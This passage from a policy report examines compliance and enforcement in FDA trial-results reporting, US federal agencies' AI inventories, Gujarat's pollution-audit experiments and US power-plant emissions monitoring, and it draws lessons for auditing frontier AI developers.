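The evidence suggests that sponsors usually comply after the FDA sends them a letter. Curtin and colleagues, who work with UAEM and want tougher enforcement, report that over 90 percent of 57 preliminary notices sent between 2013 and 2021 led to compliance. A study by Ramachandran and colleagues, as reported by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, found that sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit the missing information. By December 2023, the FDA had sent five formal notices and resolved all of them. Nobody compared these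 sponsors with similar ones who received no letter, and the FDA closes some cases without any results, for instance when a company no longer exists. Still, coincidence is an unlikely explanation for responses within about three weeks.

But a preliminary notice can only prompt the sponsor that receives it. The FDA's list contains about 40 of these notices a year for 2023 and 2024, when more than 4,000 trials were missing results. A sponsor that ignored its deadline had roughly a one in a hundred chance each year of receiving a notice, and could then post the results without paying a fine.

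The expected penalty for a breach is p × q × F, where p is the chance of detection, q is the chance of punishment after detection, and F is the fine. So far q has been zero, so the expected penalty has been zero regardless of the size of the fine or how easily a breach can be detected. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. A sponsor concerned only with the fine would sensibly have waited for a letter before complying. If sponsors reasoned this way, one would expect both the high response rate among those who received letters and the poor compliance among everyone else.

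### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

One explanation for the absence of penalties is that Congress divided the work between the NIH, which run the data bank, and the FDA, which has the main power to enforce. Chapman reports that Donald Ashley, then a compliance director at the FDA, called the programme "unique" for this reason. The division may well have slowed enforcement. Ramachandran saw no concerted effort to use the register for enforcement, even though it holds most of the evidence. But the FDA can impose fines without the NIH's permission, so the division explains poor coordination better than it explains the complete absence of penalties.

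A staff shortage better explains the small number of letters. According to the FDA, no algorithm can reliably decide whether a trial is covered, so its employees must check confidential documents by hand. The same employees review inspection reports and other possible violations that may matter more to public health. TranspariMED, which wants more enforcement, acknowledges that the law is badly written and makes monitoring slow.

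Fines take still more work. The agency must gather evidence and witnesses and prove the breach before an administrative law judge, and the sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court. This might explain why the FDA would not fine hundreds of sponsors, but not why it has fined none. By the time it issues a formal notice, it has already done the work it describes as laborious, which is checking that the law applies and that the results are missing. One successful case would also make every later letter more threatening. Other American regulators have imposed penalties for missing records on a large scale, including on financial firms that failed to keep their employees' business messages.

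The remaining explanation is that the FDA prefers not to impose fines. Its stated goal is "timely voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action". It also needs the public results less than most of their users do. A company that seeks approval for a drug gives the agency far more data than it would post on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the FDA publishes its own reviews of the products it approves. Much of the harm from a missing report falls on doctors and researchers, who cannot impose fines. The agency has not cited its lesser need for the results as a reason for its restraint, though it does cite its published reviews to explain why it prioritizes trials of unapproved products.

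The FDA's inspections may also have reassured it. Between 2017 and October 2023 it carried out more than 430 inspections of sponsors and investigators and found few breaches of the reporting rules. The sponsors it inspected were evidently not typical of those on the register. Fewer than 5 percent of preliminary notices came from inspections and complaints combined, and the rest came mainly from the agency's analysis of data. An authority that relied on inspections and complaints, as New York has relied on complaints, would have missed nearly all of the cases that led to notices.

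### What outsiders changed

DeVito and colleagues at Oxford also built a public tracker, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names each overdue trial and ranks sponsors. It also shows the fines the government could have imposed next to the fines it has collected. They created it because the FDA does not publish such compliance figures, and they were still updating it in November 2026.

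Publicity alone did little to improve punctuality at first. The tracker went live in 2018, and the share of trials reported on time was flat from July of that year until at least September 2019. The tracker might have contributed to the longer-term fall in missing results, but there is no group of untracked sponsors for comparison.

The effect on the regulator is easier to see. The FDA lists no preliminary notices between March 2016 and late February 2020, a period that includes the first three years of the final rule. The agency resumed sending them on 28 February 2020, in the same month that the *Lancet* printed the study, and sent about 30 that year. The timing suggests the study played a part, although the court ruling also came that month and the FDA had been drafting its policy on penalties since 2018. In December 2023, while UAEM's petition was pending, the FDA put all its past preliminary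 notices online, as the petition had asked, so sponsors who receive one now face some publicity even if they are never fined.

The largest change came on 30 March 2026, when the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. It had previously sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years. TranspariMED says it had proposed this approach, in which the agency writes to everyone whose trial is very likely to be covered and leaves them to check. The FDA told the magazine *Undark* that it had chosen automated email to avoid the cost of reviewing each case, according to a statement that TranspariMED reproduces.

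This considerably weakens the argument about staff. An authority with too few staff to establish who is covered can still send requests to likely candidates if it has a list of them, and the register provides one. The email may have been the first time many small sponsors heard about the duty from the FDA. Sponsors who are deliberately withholding results learned only that the agency had noticed, and it has yet to show that it will follow up with fines.

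Critics of the FDA disagree about whether that matters. DeVito welcomed the messages, which he said researchers had been asking for, and thought the messages alone might scare enough sponsors into reporting. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the UAEM petition, worried that the effort was "more symbolic than substantive", while Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted fines. Both sides may be right, because a reminder should be enough for sponsors that forgot to report but gives a company with a damaging result little reason to publish it.

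TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients under freedom of information law, check how many have since posted their results, and name those that have not. The FDA appears to have written to all the likely offenders at once, so there will be no comparable group that it did not contact. A sudden rise in reports after 30 March would still be easy to see, and the sponsors that still have not reported would form a short, well-documented list of candidates for the first fine.

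## US federal agencies' inventories of their own AI

In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their own uses of AI. Two years later, about three-quarters of the agencies that the order may have covered had not published a list. Most agencies had no obvious reason to evade this duty, because they gain little by leaving an ordinary program off a list, whereas a drug company can profit by hiding a bad trial result.

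### What agencies must list

Executive Order 13960 requires each agency to prepare an inventory of its AI every year, share it with other agencies and publish it. Congress made this a statutory duty in 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues the instructions. It set them out in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024 and again, under the second Trump administration, in M-25-21 in April 2025.

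Agencies list their AI by "use case", a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers uses that are planned, on trial, in operation or recently retired, whether the agency built the software or bought it. Agencies fill in a common template, stating what problem the AI is meant to solve, who supplied it, when it started and whether it involves personal information. For "high-impact" uses in full operation, they also answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies can report 20 everyday uses, such as summarising long reports or generating code, collectively. An agency that uses no AI must notify OMB and post a statement on its website.

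The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory. Other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most research. The 2020 order also exempted independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but some now take part, including the Federal Reserve Board, which publishes an inventory under the 2025 memorandum. Agencies can withhold sensitive entries from the public version, but OMB forbids them from doing so just to avoid embarrassment.

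OMB's guidance sets deadlines but no penalty for missing them or for omitting a system. A fine would make little sense, since it would mostly move money from one part of the government to another. OMB reviews submissions against its list of required fields, a check that can reveal blank fields but not systems the agency left out.

### The Stanford search

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, tested how far the government had carried out its own AI policy. They identified 45 requirements in Executive Order 13960, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and an earlier executive order on AI leadership. In October and November 2022 they looked for public evidence that officials had met each one, and resolved ambiguities in the agencies' favour. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. For more than half, they could not tell whether officials had met the requirement,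 so the low figure partly reflects poor public records.

For the inventories, they started from an official directory of 278 agencies and removed the exempt ones, leaving 220. They looked for each agency's inventory at the web address the government had specified, on the agency's own site, in the library at AI.gov and through a general web search. For 168 of the 220 (76 percent), they found neither a separate inventory nor any entries in the parent department's inventory.

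Some of those agencies may have had no AI, and the early instructions did not make clear whether an agency without AI had to say so. Researchers studying New York's bias audits could not resolve the same ambiguity, but Lawrence and colleagues partly resolved it using an earlier study that had searched 142 federal bodies for machine learning. That study had found at least one use at 49 of the agencies in their sample, and 23 of those 49 (47 percent) had published no inventory. The 47 percent figure is the better estimate of non-compliance, although it covers only agencies whose AI was already known.

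The published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection omitted the facial recognition system it uses to check travellers, though it had published six privacy assessments and a website about its use of the technology. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices but none from its fossil energy office, which had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Both agencies had already publicised the omitted work, so concealment is an unlikely explanation.

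After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, posted an inventory or a statement that they had no AI. The timing suggests that publicity helped, but the researchers could not show that it caused the agencies to post.

### The Government Accountability Office's review

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had filed inventories for the 2022 fiscal year, listing 1,241 use cases, of which about 200 were in operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration reported having no AI. Filing was much more common than in the Stanford sample, which included many smaller bodies and relied on public documents.

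GAO found that only five of the 20 inventories were complete and accurate. Thirteen agencies left out required information, and 346 entries did not state how far the project had progressed. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the template's options fitted and there was no "other" option. Nine agencies listed 277 research projects that the instructions told them to exclude. Four inventories included duplicates, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

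Confusion and carelessness explain these mistakes better than concealment does, because several of them lengthened the inventories by adding research projects and ordinary software. Officials told GAO about staff errors and differing interpretations of the instructions.

GAO's tests were also limited. Its staff compared each inventory with the template, looked for obvious errors and questioned officials. These checks could reveal incorrect or unfinished entries, but probably not a system that an agency had never listed, so even the five good inventories may have been incomplete.

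### Central instructions and rising counts

OMB had also missed deadlines. The AI in Government Act required it to issue guidance on acquiring and using AI by September 2021, but by November 2023 it had produced only a draft. GAO warned that agencies would develop inconsistent policies until the guidance was final.

An executive order of October 2023 required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, who took over the inventories from a mix of less senior officials. OMB issued its final memorandum in March 2024 and detailed reporting instructions that August. It also began publishing the combined inventory on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders no longer had to collect files in different formats from dozens of websites. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up review published in September 2024, examined 13 of the new order's management and staffing requirements and found that the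 responsible bodies had fully met all of them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his administration kept the chief AI officers and the inventories.

The number of use cases has since risen quickly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 710 in the 2023 round. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* puts the final 2024 total at 2,133. The latest combined inventory, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, contains 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

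| Round | Use cases | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,241 | 20 large agencies, including entries withheld from the public |
| 2023 | 710 | Entries from 21 agencies |
| 2024 | 1,757, later 2,133 | Public entries, from 41 agencies in the final count |
| 2025 | 3,611 | Entries from 41 agencies |

GAO's total included 353 entries that agencies had not made public, so the apparent fall between 2022 and 2023 does not mean that they abandoned AI. The growth rate for the latest year also depends on the baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105 percent, measured from the December 2024 figure of 1,757, but it was 69 percent measured from the final 2024 total. Government Executive also counts 56 submitting agencies while Brookings counts 41, possibly because the others reported no AI or only everyday uses.

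### Better reporting or more AI?

NASA listed 390 AI uses in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the 2025 increase did not reflect a major change in how the agency used AI. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA had changed its reporting and added research projects it had previously left out. GAO's 2023 review had criticised NASA for including research in its 2022 inventory. Excluding NASA from both years lowers growth in the government-wide total from 2024 to 2025 from 69 to 51 percent. The Department of Energy's count rose in 2023 after officials clarified what counted as research, fell the next year, and then more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025.

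Yet agencies are almost certainly using more AI too. Outside the inventories, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot in 2025. The inventories may understate this kind of growth, because an agency can report "generating first drafts" once, whether ten or ten thousand employees use AI for it. They also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report on adoption, told FedScoop that the rise probably came from both better reporting and more use, and also from NASA.

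Start dates would help to separate late reporting from new use. If an entry first appears in the 2025 inventory, the agency reported it late if the system began operating in 2022, but the use is new if it began in 2025. The template already asks for this date. Tracing a system from year to year also requires a stable identification number, but OMB left these numbers out of its combined lists for 2023 and 2024, and its latest guidance lets agencies remove them from their public inventories. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000 of them.

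Neither method would find a system that an agency had never listed. To find unlisted systems, an auditor could visit a sample of a few dozen offices each year, identify their AI from contracts, security approvals and interviews, and calculate what share of it appears in the inventory. A rise in that share would indicate better reporting, while a rise in the number of systems found would indicate more use. The auditor would not need to check all 3,611 inventory entries.

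### Incapacity as a cause of non-compliance

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to weak capacity. Agencies lacked technical staff and committed leaders, and they had to settle basic questions that the rules left open. The statutory definition of AI includes any artificial system designed to "approximate a cognitive task", which could cover much ordinary software. The instructions also did not specify whether a body such as the Federal Aviation Administration should file its own inventory or report through its parent department.

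Some of this confusion persists. Federal employees told Brookings in interviews that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times, while others had not listed them. Staff with AI skills also remain scarce. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, fewer than 3 percent explicitly mentioned AI skills, and such advertisements have declined since the workforce cuts of 2025.

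An agency could leave its inventory web page empty because the work is a low priority, rather than because it lacks the capacity to do it. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may neglect work far from their main mission, or an order from a president about to leave office. The later improvement does not show which explanation is correct, because the White House clarified its instructions and applied more pressure at the same time.

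But the improvement came without any penalty: F in the deterrence inequality was zero throughout, so a purely self-interested agency would never have filed. Clearer instructions and named officials apparently achieved a good deal, at least among organisations that had little to gain by refusing. The White House can also give orders to most agencies and shape their budgets. No regulator has that power over private firms, so the same methods may achieve less with them.

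Agencies have more reason to avoid compliance with the high-impact label, because it creates work. The 2025 memorandum gave them until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum risk-management standards or stop them. Agencies decide for themselves whether the label applies, much as employers in New York decide whether the bias audit law covers their software. The test is whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. The previous administration's test was broader and also covered AI that "significantly influenced" a decision.

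Brookings could trace 207 uses that agencies had classed as risky in 2024. Agencies kept 175 of them in the high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement used this reasoning to exclude systems, while Customs and Border Protection applied the high-impact label to similar ones. Several agencies edited their inventories around the April deadline, and some removed the label. These changes may have been honest corrections under a narrower definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that the definition's wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

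Even when agencies classified a use of AI as high-impact, they often failed to document the required safeguards. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. This could mean that the agency had not done the work or only that it had not recorded it. An inspector general, who audits an agency from within, is better placed than an outside researcher to find out which. The Small Business Administration reported in 2022 that it had no AI. In September 2026 its inspector general called for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

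## Pollution auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

A factory that pollutes more than the law allows can gain a lot from a false measurement, whereas most federal agencies had little to gain from a false AI inventory. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2009 four economists began two experiments there with the state's pollution regulator. One changed who hired, paid and checked the auditors, and the other doubled the rate of official inspections. The economists randomly chose which plants each change would affect, so they could compare those plants with similar ones that carried on as before.

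### Auditors chosen by their clients

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. The state's High Court thought inspections were failing, and in 1996 it ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an auditor visited the plant in each of three seasons, spent about a day measuring pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the Board.

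The safeguards were stricter on paper than those in New York's bias audit law. The Board certified auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. If an auditor filed an inaccurate report, the Board could strike off the auditor and void its reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

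Low audit prices were a sign that the safeguards had failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Auditors who charged so little were presumably not taking all the measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency would win an auditor more work. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the Board did not follow up on them.

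### Changing who hires and pays

The first experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The Board had no definitive list of the plants that owed an audit, so the economists started with 633 likely ones and removed those that turned out to be exempt. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, 233 of the remaining plants came under a new system with four parts:

1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
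2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
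4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants. The auditors there had no warning that anyone might repeat their work, and the results did not affect their pay. The economists could therefore compare ordinary audits with independent measurements.

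### Readings just below the limit

One of the pollutants was suspended particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets in smoke. Its legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At the plants that chose their own auditors, 93 percent of the auditors' readings were within the limit, and most were just below it.

| Share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
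|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Honest readings can also cluster just below a limit. Pollution control costs money, so a plant might clean its smoke just enough to comply. Officials friendly to industry might also have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case the backchecks would have shown the same cluster. They did not, and 59 percent of them were above the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers that would show compliance without attracting attention. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who has taken no measurement cannot know that a plant is clean, and it is easiest to report narrow compliance for every plant.

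Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off before the college's surprise visit. This could explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the backchecks, but not most of it, because plants under the new system also knew the audit date and their gap was much smaller.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

At the plants that chose their own auditors, about 56 percent of backchecks across all pollutants were within the legal limit. The auditors reported a rate about 29 percentage points higher, and those extra passes were false. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 81 percent, to about five percentage points. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still recorded far more particulate readings just below the limit than the backchecks did.

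In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was more likely to report a breach at an assigned plant than at one that had hired it, so better auditors don't explain the difference. This is also evidence against the idea that auditors became more honest simply because they had more money, since a firm could have spent the extra income on either group of plants.

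About six months after the last audit visits, the economists measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Biochemical oxygen demand is a common measure of how much oxygen wastewater will use up. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, about twice the legal limit of 30.

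The evidence for lower emissions is weaker than the evidence for more honest reports. Part of the average difference comes from several plants that had kept the old system and had extremely high readings. When the economists capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall in emissions was only 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

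The dirtiest plants changed most because the Board penalized them most heavily. Threats of closure and orders to cut off electricity made up less than 10 percent of the Board's actions over readings below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent of its actions over readings above ten times the limit. The threats were credible because about a tenth of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the study. An honest report therefore greatly increased the expected penalty for an extreme polluter but hardly changed it for a plant slightly over the limit.

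The reform did not help with plants that filed nothing, because a backcheck can only correct a reading that has been filed. Under the new system, 70 percent of plants submitted an audit each year, compared with 74 and then 64 percent under the old one, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, but the economists also found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit under the old system.

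### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can show that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system had an auditor who was assigned to it, paid centrally and subject to possible backchecks. Testing each part separately would have required more plants than the two regions had.

The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Auditors reported falling pollution at plants under the new system through 2009, then a jump of about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. They reported no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the economists did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed at the turn of the year. There is also tentative evidence that the backchecks helped. Audit firms reported more accurately on plants that had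 hired them if a college had recently checked one of their readings there, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could pocket the higher fees. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, which would work against the backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement. This reasoning is plausible, but a government that adopted only the cheapest part could not rely on the experiment to estimate the effect.

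The economists estimated that the full package cost about $1,300 per plant, including cleanup, and put its benefits at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade over time, for instance if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Twice as many inspections

Many regulators would first ask for more inspectors. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board was short of staff and had been inspecting plants less often than the law required. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more inspections would help by roughly doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants.

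Compliance rose only slightly. According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, plants that would have been just above the limit moved to just below it, and total pollution fell only modestly. Plants could have done better, since nearly all had installed the pollution control equipment the Board required, and it worked well when they ran it.

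With the additional visits, inspectors found many more plants above the limit, or above twice the limit, than they did in the comparison group. But they found no more plants at five or ten times the limit, where the Board was most likely to close a plant or cut off its power. Smaller violations usually led to a letter or a citation, a legal notice that requires a reply. The experiment therefore raised the chance of detection for plants that had almost no chance of serious punishment, so their expected penalty barely changed. The economists estimate that an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had visited it every day.

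Duflo and colleagues think the extreme polluters were missing because inspectors already knew where to look. When the Board used its own judgement, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the plants it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. They estimate that inspections the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from simulations with a model of how plants and the regulator behave, because the experiment had no group that received extra targeted inspections.

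Random checks can still be useful. A regulator that visits only suspects cannot estimate how many other firms are breaking the law, an estimate New York lacks for its bias audits. The backchecks were also random, and they helped because, at least in the second year, auditors had something to lose from any inaccurate reading, whereas plants had little to fear from an inspection unless their pollution was extreme.

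The results of the two experiments do not fit together perfectly. If the Board already knew which plants polluted most, it is not obvious why honest audits made those plants cleaner. The Board's suspicions may have been better than chance but its evidence still poor. It judged a year of emissions from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each, while a proper audit took three days of measurements. Or the first experiment's estimate of the fall in emissions may be too high because of the few extreme plants in the comparison group.

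The economists concluded that the Board needed better information and milder, more certain penalties. Closing a plant is so drastic that the Board seldom does it, so ordinary violations carry almost no penalty. Three of the four economists later tested instruments that send readings directly to the regulator, which would make auditors unnecessary. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* cites both experiments as evidence that India's rules are strict but weakly enforced, and presents tradable pollution permits as an alternative. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, likewise describes compliance in Gujarat as often low despite the audits and inspections. None of this later work repeats the audit reform, so it does not show whether the gains would last beyond two years.

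### From factories to AI developers

The conflict of interest is the part of the Gujarat case that applies most directly to AI. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses "third-party auditor" only for someone the audited organisation has not hired, and calls a hired outsider an "external auditor". By these definitions, Gujarat's original auditors were external, as are those who audit hiring software for employers in New York. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that non-disclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for work can compromise auditors hired by technology companies. It cites earlier research that supports having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

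One proposal is an oversight board that could consider compulsory rotation of auditors and discipline those who break the rules. Gujarat's rules already provided for both, but they did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors of leading AI companies to disclose their financial relationships, and for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Disclosure alone would probably have changed little in Gujarat, where everyone in the trade already knew who paid whom. The experiment better supports the paper's call to explore other ways of paying auditors.

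Assigning auditors at random is harder with only a handful of frontier developers. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms shared hundreds of similar plants, so the economists could rank the firms by accuracy and pay them accordingly. A ranking of three or four AI auditors, each with one or two clients, would mostly reflect which clients they had. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where starting with a new client is costly. They add that auditors in a market with few firms may protect their reputations more carefully, although recent American experience in finance suggests this is not enough without oversight. A regulator with only five developers to inspect can visit them all, but still has to choose which records to check at each.

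The larger difference is in measurement. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large and systematic gap points to a careless or dishonest auditor. Teams testing whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack may honestly disagree because they used different prompts, tools or amounts of time. A regulator could make their results comparable by fixing the method in advance, but developers could then prepare their models for the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to choose their own methods and criteria, and for protection against such gaming, which makes an independent repeat harder to interpret.

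As a partial solution, the first auditor could choose the test in secret, and a second team could run the same test on the same stored version of the model. This is easier than measuring pollution in one respect, because a stored model, unlike a factory's emissions, does not change between visits. The second team would still need to confirm that the stored version was the one the company used. Repeat measurement should work better for records of physical activity, such as how many chips ran and for how long, than for a judgement that a model is safe.

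A regulator that adopted all of this would still need penalties that developers expect it to use. The most heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had reason to expect penalties because they had seen the Board cut off electricity to neighbouring plants. More accurate audits of AI developers would not create comparable pressure if the regulator had never acted on an audit.

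## Continuous emissions monitors at US power plants

American power plants measure their own pollution, and they would save money by under-reporting it, as the factories in Gujarat did. Yet in 2022 every plant in the US Acid Rain Program held enough permits to cover the emissions it reported. Congress created the programme in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide (SO2), which comes from burning coal, makes rain acidic and harms people's health. Plants must account for emissions in every hour they operate, and a plant that loses part of this record may have to pay for more pollution than it emitted.

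The programme is a cap-and-trade system in which the EPA issues a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of SO2. A plant that emits less than its allocation can sell or save its spare allowances, and a plant that emits more must buy some. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) calls monitoring and accounting the "backbone" of such programmes. A plant needs no allowance for a ton it fails to report, so under-reporting would raise real emissions above the cap.

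Regulators could work out who was covered fairly easily. According to the EPA, the first phase began in 1995 with 263 generating units at 110 plants, most of them coal-burning, and another 182 units joined them. Since 2000 the programme has covered more than 2,000 units, including all new ones and older ones that serve generators of over 25 megawatts. The owner must register each unit and name a representative, who is responsible for the accuracy of its data. Power stations are hard for a regulator to overlook, whereas New York City cannot see which employers use hiring software.

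### Measuring every hour

The EPA first published the monitoring rules, Part 75 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in January 1993. At a coal-fired unit, one instrument measures the concentration of SO2 in the chimney gas and another measures how fast the gas flows. Software combines the two readings to get the mass emitted each hour. A plant therefore can't lower its measured emissions by diluting the gas with air, because the flow rises as the concentration falls.

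Units that burn oil or gas can instead calculate their SO2 emissions from the amount of fuel they burn and its sulphur content, and some very small emitters can use standard estimates. All units must account for emissions during start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions. Some coal plants have a scrubber, which removes most of the SO2 from the exhaust gas, and a second chimney that bypasses it. If the plant does not monitor that chimney, it must generally report, for every hour it uses the bypass, the highest SO2 concentration the unit could produce.

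A monitor can drift or break, so the plant has to keep testing it.

| Frequency | Test of the monitor |
|---|---|
| Daily | Compare its reading with a known value |
| Quarterly | Check gas monitors at several known concentrations |
| Quarterly | Compare the measured gas flow with the unit's output of electricity or steam |
| Once or twice a year | Compare its readings with simultaneous measurements by an EPA reference method |

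If a monitor's readings are within 7.5 percent of the reference method, the plant can test it once a year instead of twice, which gives the owner a reason to maintain it well. If the test shows that the monitor reads systematically low, the plant must adjust later readings upward. The quarterly check of gas flow against electrical output needs no new measurement. A boiler should produce about the same flow of gas whenever it generates the same amount of electricity, so a fall in measured flow without a fall in output suggests a faulty monitor.

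Plants arrange most of this testing themselves, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors, so it is not independent verification. Part 75 requires plants to give the state and the EPA's regional office 21 days' notice of the reference test, unless those agencies waive it, so inspectors can watch. State and local agencies also carry out most field audits. In the simplest audit, inspectors examine the equipment and records and watch a daily test. In the most demanding one, they test the monitor themselves, which some agencies lack the equipment or expertise to do.

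### Quarterly files and automatic checks

Plants send their hourly data to the EPA electronically within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If 2,000 units ran all year, they would produce about 17.5 million hourly SO2 values, too many for any staff to read. The EPA therefore gives plants a program that checks a file before they submit it. Plants correct most errors at this stage, and the vast majority of official submissions contain no errors.

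A plant can file on time with errors it has not managed to fix. The EPA accepts minor errors but keeps a file with a critical error out of its official database until an EPA analyst and the plant have resolved it. Because plants file quarterly, there is time to do this before their emissions are compared with their allowances each year.

The standard format also gives the EPA comparable data from every covered unit, so it can search for suspicious patterns across all plants. One of its tools looks for monitors with long breakdowns, repeated test failures or signs of a leaking probe, which helps inspectors choose the few plants they visit. The EPA also audits plants from its offices, and EPA (2023) provides template emails for these audits, with follow-up questions for the plant and an invitation for state officials to take part.

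The Cross-State Air Pollution Rule has adopted the same monitoring rules, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). A carbon dioxide market that ten north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states were running in 2009 also adopted them.

### What a missing record costs

Part 75 requires the plant's software to enter a substitute value for each hour of missing data. If plants could leave those hours blank, they would benefit from a monitor that broke down whenever emissions were high. The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the unit's operating hours for which the monitor has produced valid data. Hours after a monitor fails an accuracy test also count as missing, unless the plant has a valid backup measurement.

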